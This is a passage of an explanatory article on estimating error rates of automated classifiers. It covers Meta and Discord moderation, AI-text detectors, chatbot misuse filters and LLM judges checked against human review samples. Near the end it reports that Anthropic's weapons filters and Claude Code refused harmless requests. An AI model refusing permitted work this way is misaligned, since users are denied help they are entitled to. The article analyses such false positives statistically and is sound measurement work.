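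Meta also publishes an estimated number of wrong removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it calculates this number separately for each type of violation and then adds up the results, because some types are much more common than others. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. That makes 15 million wrong removals for spam and 2.4 million for violence and incitement. Applying the overall precision of 94.4% to the violence category would give only about 450,000 wrong removals, less than a fifth of the true number.

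When Meta has too few samples of one type, it uses the precision of the next broader group. This brings back the averaging problem for the rarest categories.

### Sampling for rare violations

To learn what the system missed, platforms estimate the base rate of violations, which they call prevalence. They can count uploads, which gives every video the same weight, or views, which weights each video by how often it was watched. A sample of views mostly measures what the system missed, since people can't view a video that the platform has already removed.

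Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* explains that a simple random sample of YouTube videos contains too few violations to be useful. Reviewers need to find roughly 100 violations to estimate prevalence with a relative error of at most 20%. The number of rare events in a random sample has a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, so a sample expected to contain 100 violations will, 95% of the time, contain between about 80 and 120. If 0.05% of videos break a rule, reviewers would have to watch about 200,000 videos to find 100 that do. Simple random samples at YouTube often contained no examples of the rarer violations.

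The solution is to use the classifier's score to guide the sampling. In stratified sampling, the analyst sorts videos into bands by score, samples each band separately, and weights each band's result by the band's share of all videos. In score-weighted sampling, a video's chance of selection rises with its score, and the analyst corrects for this with inverse-probability weights, as Stripe did for its released payments.

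The rule for releasing blocked payments applies here too. If every review costs the same, a video's chance of selection should be proportional to the standard deviation of outcomes at its score. Because violations are rare, that standard deviation is close to the square root of the violation rate at that score. If violations are 400 times as common in one score band as in another, reviewers should pick videos from the first band 20 times as often.

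Here is an invented example with 30,000 reviews.

| | High scores | All other scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Share that break the rule | 4% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Simple random sample: videos reviewed | 300 | 29,700 | 30,000 |
| Violations found | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Score-weighted sample: videos reviewed | 5,040 | 24,960 | 30,000 |
| Violations found | 202 | 2 or 3 | about 204 |

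The margin of error is about 51% for the simple random sample and 27% for the weighted sample. A simple random sample would need about 106,000 reviews to reach 27%.

The weighted sample contains twice the 100 violations in Liu's rule but still misses the 20% target, because the rule applies only to a simple random sample. The 202 violations with high scores carry small weights. A fifth of all violations are in the low-score band, and the estimate for that band depends on two or three violating videos. Reviewers would find none of them about 8% of the time. The estimated prevalence would then drop to about 0.04%, which is too low, and the usual formula would give its smallest margin of error, about 14%.

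Liu warns about this effect and recommends a version of Wilson's interval for stratified samples. Another safeguard is to pick between 10% and 50% of the sample purely at random. If that share is 10%, no video can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a purely random sample of the same size.

Developers often train a classifier on a set with extra violations, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a violation, and the analyst has to estimate that chance from past reviews. If reviewers have found no violations in a band of scores, the estimated chance for that band is zero, and they will never look there again. People who upload banned videos may learn to get low scores, so Liu suggests relying on recent reviews.

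Some reviews are also unfinished when the analyst calculates the result. If confirming a violation takes longer than clearing a harmless video, leaving out unfinished reviews makes the prevalence estimate too low. Liu advises waiting until few are unfinished.

The same kind of sampling can measure precision for a small group of removals, such as those under one rule in one language, which would barely appear in a random sample of all removals. However, Liu assumes throughout that reviewers never make mistakes.

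### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

Let P be the true precision. Let a be the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold, and w the share of wrong flags that they uphold. Then

observed precision = P × a + (1 − P) × w.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts and 830 of the flags are correct. Reviewers uphold 98% of the correct flags (813) and 50% of the wrong ones (85). They uphold 898 in total, so the observed precision is 90% when the true precision is 83%. Solving the equation for P gives

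P = (observed precision − w) / (a − w),

which here is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 83%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

An error rate of 50% on wrong flags is plausible because the classifier flagged these posts for looking like violations, and a hurried reviewer may make the same mistake. The correction depends heavily on w. The table shows the true precision when reviewers uphold 90% of all flags and 98% of the correct ones.

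| Share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold | True precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 56% |

The correction also widens the confidence interval, because it divides by a − w. If reviewers check 1,000 flags and uphold 900, the interval for observed precision is 88% to 92%. With w at 50%, the interval for true precision is 79% to 87%, about twice as wide. This treats a and w as exactly known, and uncertainty in either would widen the interval further.

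To estimate w, a platform needs posts whose true label it trusts. Testing reviewers on ordinary harmless posts, such as holiday photos, would give a value near zero even if they often misjudged the confusing posts they see in practice. A better test is to have specialists with more time check a random part of the re-read sample. In the example, reviewers upheld 898 flags and rejected 102. If the specialists checked 200 of the upheld flags and 50 of the rejected ones, they would find about 19 wrong flags in the first group and 8 correct ones in the second. Precision is then 0.898 × (181/200) + 0.102 × (8/50), or 83%. This assumes that the specialists are right, so the platform still has to decide whose reading of the rule counts.

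In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If that is right, the old figure was about a third too low. Changes in training could also raise or lower measured precision.

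### Reviewers who know what the machine decided

People tend to go along with a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who sees the note "removed for hate speech" above a post may be more inclined to find hate speech in it. If this bias raises w from 30% to 50% in the example, observed precision rises from 86% to 90% even though the classifier hasn't improved.

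Even with the note hidden, a reviewer whose queue contains only removed posts knows that the system flagged every one of them. The platform can fix this by mixing in posts that the system left up. It is unclear from Meta's description of its method whether its labellers can tell what the system decided.

A platform can measure the effect with a small experiment in which a random half of the reviewers see the verdict and the others judge the same posts without it. If those who see it uphold 90% of the flags and the others uphold 86%, seeing the verdict accounts for the four-point difference.

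Reviewers and models can also agree because the models learned from reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers often mistook a certain kind of joke for a threat, the models will too, and other reviewers with the same habits will probably approve the removals.

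### Estimating from several reviewers

Another way to correct for mistakes is to have several people judge each post and compare their verdicts. A majority vote may not help. If three reviewers each uphold 98% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones, and judge independently, the majority upholds nearly all correct flags but still half of the wrong ones. Observed precision rises from 90% with one reviewer to 91% with three, further from the true 83%.

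Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979, using the example of anaesthetists who disagreed about patients' fitness for surgery. It estimates each reviewer's error rates and the true labels together, without any trusted answers. The method starts by treating the majority verdict on each post as the truth and works out how often each reviewer departs from it. It then calculates the probability that each post is a violation, giving more weight to reviewers with low error rates. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

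A majority vote discards the information in the pattern of disagreement. The table shows how the verdicts on 1,000 flags would split on average in the example. The platform sees only the last column.

| Reviewers who uphold the flag | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 781 | 21 | 802 |
| Two | 48 | 64 | 112 |
| One | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| None | 0 | 21 | 21 |

Reviewers uphold 98% of correct flags, so a majority will almost never reject one, and the posts in the last two rows must be nearly all wrong flags. About three times as many posts have one vote to uphold as have none. If the three reviewers vote independently, that ratio means each upholds about half of the wrong flags. All three would then reject one wrong flag in eight, so the 21 posts with no votes imply about 170 wrong flags and a precision of 83%.

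Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the classifier's precision and each reviewer's two error rates. Two reviewers give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so two are not enough without further assumptions.

The method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently given the true label. Suppose instead that all three reviewers uphold 85 of the 170 wrong flags and none uphold the other 85. Each reviewer still upholds half of the wrong flags, but the last column of the table becomes 866, 48, 1 and 85. Dawid and Skene's method would then wrongly estimate that precision is about 91.5% and that reviewers never uphold a wrong flag. Adding more reviewers who make the same mistakes would only make the result look more certain.

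Moderators often make the same mistakes because they have the same training and follow the same manual. They may all misread a word if none of them speaks the user's dialect, and seeing the classifier's verdict may lead them all to repeat its mistakes. Several copies of one AI model used as reviewers would be even more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Meta's figures and what they divide by

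Meta has published several figures for its own mistakes, and they use different denominators.

| Period | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% may have been mistakes | removals, leaving out large spam attacks |
| July to September 2025 | over 90% correct on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | removals |
| July to September 2025 | under 0.1% removed wrongly | everything users posted |
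| End of June 2026 | about 91% correct on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | removals |

The 0.1% and the "over 90%" describe the same mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that about one removal in ten was an error, and that fewer than one in every 1,000 posts was removed by mistake. The second rate is lower mostly because Meta removes under 1% of posts.

The counts show that 0.1% is a loose upper limit. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's totals for the quarter as more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts. If they produced 200 billion, about 0.03% were wrongly removed.

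Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) includes the December 2024 estimate and states that Meta had since halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta didn't explain how it calculated the reduction. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next. If a company removes half as many posts at the same precision, it makes half as many mistakes. Social Media Today raised this objection about Meta's later figures too. Meta's published precision figures only partly answer it, because Meta didn't publish a comparable figure for 2024. The 10% to 20% estimate excludes spam attacks, and the later figures cover "the majority" of enforcement, which may be a different set of removals.

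By mid-2026 precision on Instagram had reached about 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is good evidence of improvement if Meta kept its reviewers' standards constant. Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Late in 2025 a bug more than doubled wrong removals for what Meta called a very brief period. If that period was three days, the bug would have added only about 3% to the quarter's wrong removals.

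### A leaked figure for one language

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that contain a much worse result. *Politico* reported in 2021 that, according to the documents, Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. York and McSherry (2026) call the statistic "jarring" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

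The 77% is probably the share of Arabic posts deleted by the algorithms as terrorist content that were non-violent, which gives a precision of 23%. Read literally, the wording means that the algorithms deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts, which would have made Facebook almost unusable for Arabic speakers. The percentage alone doesn't show how many posts the staff checked, how they chose them or who judged them. A non-violent post can also break a terrorism rule, for example by praising a banned group, so precision under the rule itself could be higher.

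Even so, the 77% figure is useful because a global average can't rule it out. Facebook's 36.5 million wrong removals, at a precision of just over 90%, imply at least 365 million removals in a quarter. If 2 million of those were Arabic posts that the system took for terrorism, and 77% of them were mistakes, that would be about 1.5 million wrong removals, or 0.4% of all removals, too few to notice in the overall precision. The users affected would mostly be Arabic speakers, many of them writing about wars in their own countries.

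### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

During 2026 Meta moved much of its moderation from people to large language models. The Decoder reports that models had replaced about half of human moderation requests and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In November, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Constantin quotes a spokesman giving the same two percentages in July.

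Neither percentage gives the AI's precision, because both are relative to a human error rate that Meta left out. Suppose "mistakes" means wrong removals. If human reviewers make 90 correct removals and 10 wrong ones, the AI makes 99 correct and 8.7 wrong, so its precision is 92%, compared with 90% for the humans. If humans make 70 correct and 30 wrong, the AI makes 77 correct and 26.1 wrong, so its precision is 75%, compared with 70%. Both results fit the claim. If "mistakes" also includes harmful posts that the reviewer left up, the calculation is different.

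The tests must also have used a reference label more reliable than the reviewers' own verdicts, since otherwise the reviewers could not have been wrong. Meta's statement doesn't identify its source. Specialists who took more time would be a good source. A second set of ordinary reviewers would be a poor one, because a model trained on reviewers' past decisions may agree with them more consistently than they agree with each other.

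Employees gave the *Guardian* a contrary account, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. An insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout had too little oversight.

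Both accounts could be true. An average improvement of 13% could come from large gains in English and losses in smaller languages. Models could also do well on test posts and badly on accounts, where a wrong ban harms the user far more than the loss of one post. But employees hear about failures because users complain, and they have no similar way to hear about the mistakes the AI avoided. Their account is good evidence that certain kinds of error exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Meta could settle much of the disagreement by publishing precision by language for both AI and human decisions, as judged by reviewers who don't know which made each decision.

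Cutting staff may also affect the measurements. Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence that their decisions are correct.

### A count without a denominator

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned thousands of users. Its safety system, which compares uploaded images with known illegal material, had matched harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game *Minecraft*. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended their account for child abuse material over a *Minecraft* screenshot.

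Discord expects some false matches, so a match is only supposed to pause a user's uploads until a member of staff has looked at the image. 楊 (2026) reports in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, that two bugs broke this process. One banned the account immediately, and the other kept the ban in place even after a reviewer had cleared the image. The bugs had affected about 8,200 accounts since May, plus 200 more in a single weekend, and Discord restored them all.

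These 8,400 bans are false positives. Calculating precision would also require Discord to disclose how many accounts it banned correctly through the same system. If there were 8,400, precision was 50%, and if there were 100,000, it was 92%. The count of false positives may also be too low, because it would miss any user banned after a reviewer wrongly confirmed a match.

The case also shows that human review protects users only if its decisions take effect. Discord's reviewers had been clearing these images for weeks, so the company could have estimated precision from the share of matches they rejected and noticed a rise in false matches without waiting for users to complain.

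### Error rates under European law

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content, and the European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The obligation took effect for all providers in February 2024, but companies' reports differed so much that they were hard to compare. Common templates have applied since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026. The largest platforms and search engines must publish twice a year, and others once.

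Error rates reported on a common template are comparable only if companies also measure errors in the same way. In the example of a million removals, a company that counts restored posts would report an error rate of 2%. A company that re-reads a random sample might report 17% for the same system, and would look worse because it measured properly. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to re-read a random sample, hide the original verdict from reviewers, and publish the sample size and the reviewers' own error rate.

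The layout can also cause confusion. Maynard has combined the reports for the second half of 2025 from companies including Meta, TikTok, X and Google on one website. Google splits its figures for each service into several sub-reports, such as one for advertisements, so readers must add them up. The site treats cells that companies left empty as zero or not applicable, but an empty error rate doesn't show that the rate was zero or that there was nothing to measure.

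The Act also requires the largest platforms to break their accuracy figures down by the official languages of the EU's member states. This is more informative than a global average because it could reveal a classifier that works well in English and badly in Greek. But Arabic isn't one of those languages, so a platform could comply without revealing a problem like the one in the leaked Facebook documents.

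Reviewers who re-read a post can at least see the words and pictures that the rule covers. Re-reading an essay that software has marked as written by AI helps much less, because the text may contain nothing that shows who wrote it.

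## AI-text detectors and AI misuse filters: known negatives and machine judges

A teacher who pastes an essay into an AI-text detector may get back a score such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks whether that is the probability that a chatbot wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some stage, or the share of the text that looks machine-made. Whatever the score means, it can quickly become an accusation if the assignment ruled out AI. Only the student knows the truth, and the teacher can't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on professional writers in a similar position, who say that detectors falsely flagged their work.

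Asking experts to read the text helps only a little. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at an American graduate programme rate 100 application essays for signs of AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had labelled half of the essays AI-written and half human. In a pair with one essay of each kind, the one labelled AI-written would get the higher rating about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the labels came from GPTZero, this figure measures only how well the officers agreed with the detector.

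### Text that must be human

Hardly anyone could have had a chatbot write an essay before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so if a detector flags an essay from 2021, the flag is wrong. Essays that old are known negatives, meaning their true label is certain to be negative. The share of them that a detector flags is its false-positive rate on old text, which can be measured without anyone judging who wrote each essay. Wheeler's *Pangram is good* describes a test on 800 legal briefs in which a detector called Pangram made one false flag. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.7% for the false-positive rate.

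Pangram's maker has run the same kind of test on a much larger scale. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, describes sets of 10,000 to 10 million internet texts from before ChatGPT, kept out of the detector's training. He puts the overall false-positive rate at about 1 in 10,000, with 0.004% for academic essays, 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes, which tend to be short and aren't written in full sentences. The Decoder reports that the company gives a rate of 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 documents, for Pangram 4, released in 2026.

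Emi also describes an early version of the detector that did very well on a large set of old Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that people had collected by hand. The human articles in the large set contained strangely formatted pronunciation guides, and the detector had learned to look for those. Even a large test set can hide a mistake like this if it comes from the same source as the training data.

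Isley and colleagues had essays that a vendor is unlikely to have seen. Their data cover 7,462 applications to the graduate programme, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so they treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. The table gives the share of applicants in those years who had at least one essay flagged.

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
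|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero says "AI" with high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero says "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram says "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram says "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

The strict definitions wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants with GPTZero and 0.3% with Pangram. Also counting "mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI) raised Pangram's rate more than twentyfold, so a university that acts on "mixed" verdicts can't rely on an error rate that counts only "AI" verdicts. Isley and colleagues chose the strict definitions because those kept the average below 1% on these same essays, so both rates may be slightly too low.

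The vendor's figure looks too low next to these. If 0.3% of applicants were wrongly flagged and each submitted five essays, Pangram's false-positive rate was roughly 0.06% per essay, or one in 1,700. That is still low, but it is about 15 times the 0.004% that Emi gives for academic essays, though the two tests used different versions of the detector. Emi's figure for a rival detector, GPTZero, looks too high. He measured a false-positive rate of 2% on a small set of essays his company chose, while the rate on the admissions essays was between 0.1% and 0.3% per essay.

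Isley and colleagues stripped out headers, essay questions and leftover formatting before running the detectors. This changed the result for 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the heading, may get a higher error rate than the published one.

### Small tests, free detectors and single sentences

Other independent tests found no errors for some detectors, but they were small. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran three detectors on 495 passages of blogs, fiction and science from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. By the rule of three, zero out of 495 is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to flag either all of an author's work or none of it, the test is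 equivalent to about 99 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 3%.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. Those texts came from a public benchmark, and Pangram warns in its detector's documentation that anyone can train on a benchmark once it is public. Epoch AI's authors are well known, so vendors may also have trained on their work.

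Good results for the two leading products are not evidence that other detectors work. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and four detectors flagged nearly everything. In an often-quoted 2023 test, described by Schnell, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues looked for a similar bias against international applicants in the newer commercial products and found none. A claim such as "AI detectors are wrong 61% of the time" should therefore specify the product and the date.

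A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as a document or a sentence. Turnitin, which sells checking software to universities, ran its detector on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT. It reported a false-positive rate below 1% for documents in which it judged more than 20% of the writing to be AI, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). For single sentences it reported 4%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. At that rate, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two wrongly highlighted on average, and if the errors were independent, 87% of such essays would have at least one. Both rates can be right, but the document rate doesn't apply when a teacher treats one highlighted sentence as evidence of cheating.

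### From old text to the precision of an accusation

Precision depends on the base rate, and nobody knows what share of students cheat. Fortunately, the detector's own flag rate can partly take its place. Let f be the false-positive rate, b the base rate and F the share of all essays that the detector flags. Wrong flags make up f × (1 − b) of all essays, which can't be more than f. So

precision = 1 − f × (1 − b) / F, which is at least 1 − f / F.

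In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56.1% of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' data. If it still wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest applicants, at least 98.6% of those flags were correct.

At the same false-positive rate, a flag is less reliable when flags are rare. Washington State University cancelled its detector contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that at a false-positive rate of 1%, almost 1,500 of them were likely flagged wrongly. That is a good reason to worry about students, but judging how reliable a flag was also requires the total number of flags. At that 1% rate, at least 90% of the flags were right if the detector flagged 15,000 assignments, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 50% if it flagged 3,000.

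The university also found that a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. That fraction isn't an error rate either, because the cleared cases, like Michigan's reversed fraud findings, include both innocent people and people whose guilt nobody could prove.

### Whether today's writers resemble those of 2021

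All of these lower limits assume that the false-positive rate measured on old text also applies to recent text. This can't be checked with known negatives, because nobody can be sure that a human wrote a given recent text.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

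Theologians may have used chatbots more than chemists did, in which case the flags are right. But people who read a lot of chatbot prose may also begin to write like it, in which case some of the flags are wrong. Karr and colleagues therefore call these figures flag rates, not false-positive rates. Theology's traditional style can't fully explain the flags, since none of the 74 older theology abstracts was flagged, but a recent change in style could.

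Park and colleagues provide some evidence that style alone can change a detector's error rate. They compared original manuscripts with versions corrected by human editors, so the author and content stayed the same. After editing, one detector's false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. These were free detectors, and commercial ones may be steadier. But if an editor can shift the rate by seven or nine points, writers' exposure to chatbots over a few years might shift it too.

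The meaning of "AI-written" has also become less clear since 2021. Karr and colleagues asked a chatbot to improve the prose of each abstract, and Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. Those flags are errors only if the rule allows AI help with language. In a study of 81 essays of known origin, Turnitin tended to overstate minor use of AI and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Essays from before ChatGPT include no such borderline cases, so testing a detector on those essays can't show how it treats partial use of AI.

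Known negatives also can't be used to measure recall. Isley and colleagues think that AI use among applicants was probably higher than their figures, because vendors set their detectors to avoid false accusations and accept more misses. They couldn't measure the misses because no applicant's text was reliably labeled as AI-written.

### Filters on chatbots

AI companies run classifiers on their chatbots to catch people who want help with weapons, hacking or fraud. When a classifier flags a request, the company may block the answer or ban the account. Whether the flag is right often depends on what the user intends, which the words may not reveal. A medical student, a novelist and someone planning an attack could all ask, in the same words, how a nerve agent affects the body. If the filter blocks the answer, nobody finds out what the user would have done with it.

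A company can avoid judging intent if it defines a violation by the content of a request alone. Precision then measures how often the flagged requests break the company's rule, and a toxicologist's request that breaks the rule counts as a correct flag.

Reviewing these flags is harder than reviewing deleted posts because the conversations are private. Companies promise to limit when staff may read them, and some business customers have contracts under which the company keeps no copy. Users who agree to share their conversations probably differ from those who refuse, so the flags they share aren't a random sample. There is also no archive of chatbot conversations from before misuse was possible. A company can write harmless test requests, but a low error rate on questions about baking is weak evidence of a low error rate on questions from a virology laboratory.

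A company can always count how much traffic its filter blocks. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a filter against requests for help with dangerous weapons raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version.

The total flag rate F limits the harm to innocent users. If a filter blocks 0.05% of conversations, it wrongly blocks at most 0.05% of them. This bound requires no labels, but it doesn't determine precision, the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags can't outnumber the real cases of misuse, so precision is at most b / F, where b is again the base rate. The table applies this to a million conversations, of which the filter blocks 500.

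| Real misuse among a million conversations | Highest possible precision | Fewest possible wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 490 |
| 100 | 20% | 400 |
| 500 or more | 100% | 0 |

People who try to build such weapons with a chatbot's help are presumably very rare, so if "misuse" means real intent, the precision of a filter like this is probably low. That may be acceptable when a wrong flag denies the user one answer and a miss could contribute to many deaths, but it would be much harder to justify for a filter that bans accounts.

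The cap also applies only to traffic as a whole. Suppose 1% of conversations are about biology and all 500 blocked conversations are harmless ones from that group. The filter then wrongly blocks 5% of biology conversations, and some biologists will have a conversation blocked every week.

Since 2025, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have publicly reported that it refused harmless requests as policy violations. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its weapons filters sometimes flag normal content, and said it had cut these false positives tenfold since first describing the filters. The complaints show that wrong flags happen, and a flag rate of 0.05% could mean thousands of them a day on a busy service. Anthropic's tenfold cut, like Meta's halved mistakes, doesn't establish precision, because the filters may be flagging less of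 everything.

### A machine judge and 500 human reviews

A company that can't have staff read 100,000 blocked conversations can have a language model judge whether each one broke the rules. The model will make mistakes, but the company can have people review a small random sample, estimate the model's average error from it, and correct the overall result. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it resembles older methods in survey sampling. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes the calculation as the machine's average over all the data plus the average gap between machine and truth in the sample.

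Suppose the judge reads all 100,000 flags and upholds 94%. Human reviewers read a random 500 of them and uphold 90%.

| | Reviewers uphold | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge upholds | 445 | 25 | 470 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

In the sample, the judge's rate is four points too high, so the estimate is 94% − 4% = 90%. This matches the reviewers' figure only because the judge also upheld exactly 94% of the sample. If it had upheld 96% of the 500, the sample would have contained more easy cases than the flags as a whole, the gap would have been six points, and the estimate would have been 88%.

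This adjustment for an unrepresentative sample is what makes the estimate more accurate. With human reviews alone, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500), or 2.6 points. With the judge, the uncertainty comes from the gap between judge and reviewers. They disagree on 30 of the 500 cases, or 6%, and the average gap is 4%, so the margin is

1.96 × √((0.06 − 0.04²) / 500) = 2.1 points.

The judge's sampling error over 100,000 flags adds almost nothing to this. Without the judge, human reviewers would need to read about 770 conversations to reach 2.1 points, so the judge saves about 270 reviews.

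The benefit of using the judge depends on how often the two disagree. If they disagreed on 4% of cases, with the same average gap, the margin would be 1.7 points. If they disagree on more than about 9%, the margin is wider than with no judge. The analyst can avoid this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight, or none.

### When the judge and the filter make the same mistakes

If a company builds its judge from the same model as its filter, or trains both on the same examples, the judge will tend to approve the filter's mistakes. In the extreme case it upholds every flag. The reviewers' sample then shows a ten-point gap, the estimate returns to 90%, and the margin is again 2.6 points. The company has gained nothing from the judge, but the estimate is still sound.

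The main risk is skipping the human sample. The judge's precision estimate of 94% has a margin of error of only 0.15 points on 100,000 flags, so it would look nearly exact despite being four points too high. A judge that upheld every flag would give an estimate of 100%, regardless of the true precision.

The correction also fails if the reviewers share the judge's blind spot, for example because they read its verdict first. Farahat, who used this method on labelled job advertisements to study whether remote jobs pay more, found a hint that seeing extra information can shift a reader's verdicts. The relationship between a job's salary and whether the reader labelled it remote was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary, although the difference wasn't conclusive.

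Even careful review can miss a judge's consistent errors on a small group. If 1% of the flags concern conversations in Swahili and the judge wrongly upholds all of them, the 500 reviews will include about five of these flags. Five reviews hardly affect the overall figure and are far too few to measure precision in Swahili. The company could send reviewers more cases from such groups and reweight the results, as YouTube does for rare violations.

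Reviewing only the flags leaves the misses unmeasured, with or without a machine judge's help. Farahat's language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. Compared with the employers' own entries, it made about 300 wrong flags and 2,600 misses. Most of the 300 were remote jobs that the employer had entered wrongly, so a check of the flags would have shown excellent precision. Yet the model missed 55% of remote jobs, and those it missed were better paid than those it caught, so its labels understated the pay advantage of remote jobs by nearly 40%. Farahat corrected this with a sample of both flagged and unflagged advertisements, in which a single reading could represent 300 records.

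### Estimates from a model's own confidence

Some methods use no new labels. Białek and colleagues' method, designed for labels that arrive late, turns a model's confidence scores into calibrated probabilities. The expected precision is the average probability among the flagged items. For four flagged items with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80% and 66%, it is 85%.

The estimate is exact if the calibration is perfect. Białek and colleagues prove that, when it isn't, the estimate's error for measures such as accuracy can't exceed the average calibration error over all cases. For precision, the limit is the average calibration error among the flagged cases, which is harder to keep small. A filter that flags 0.05% of traffic could have an average calibration error of only 0.05% overall even if every flag was wrong.

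The calibration uses past labelled cases, so it is valid only if the relationship between a case and its label stays the same, an assumption statisticians call covariate shift. Student essays violate this assumption. A polished essay on leadership was written by a human in 2021 but may well be AI-written in 2026, even if the words are the same. A method calibrated only on essays from 2021 would count every flag today as a false positive.

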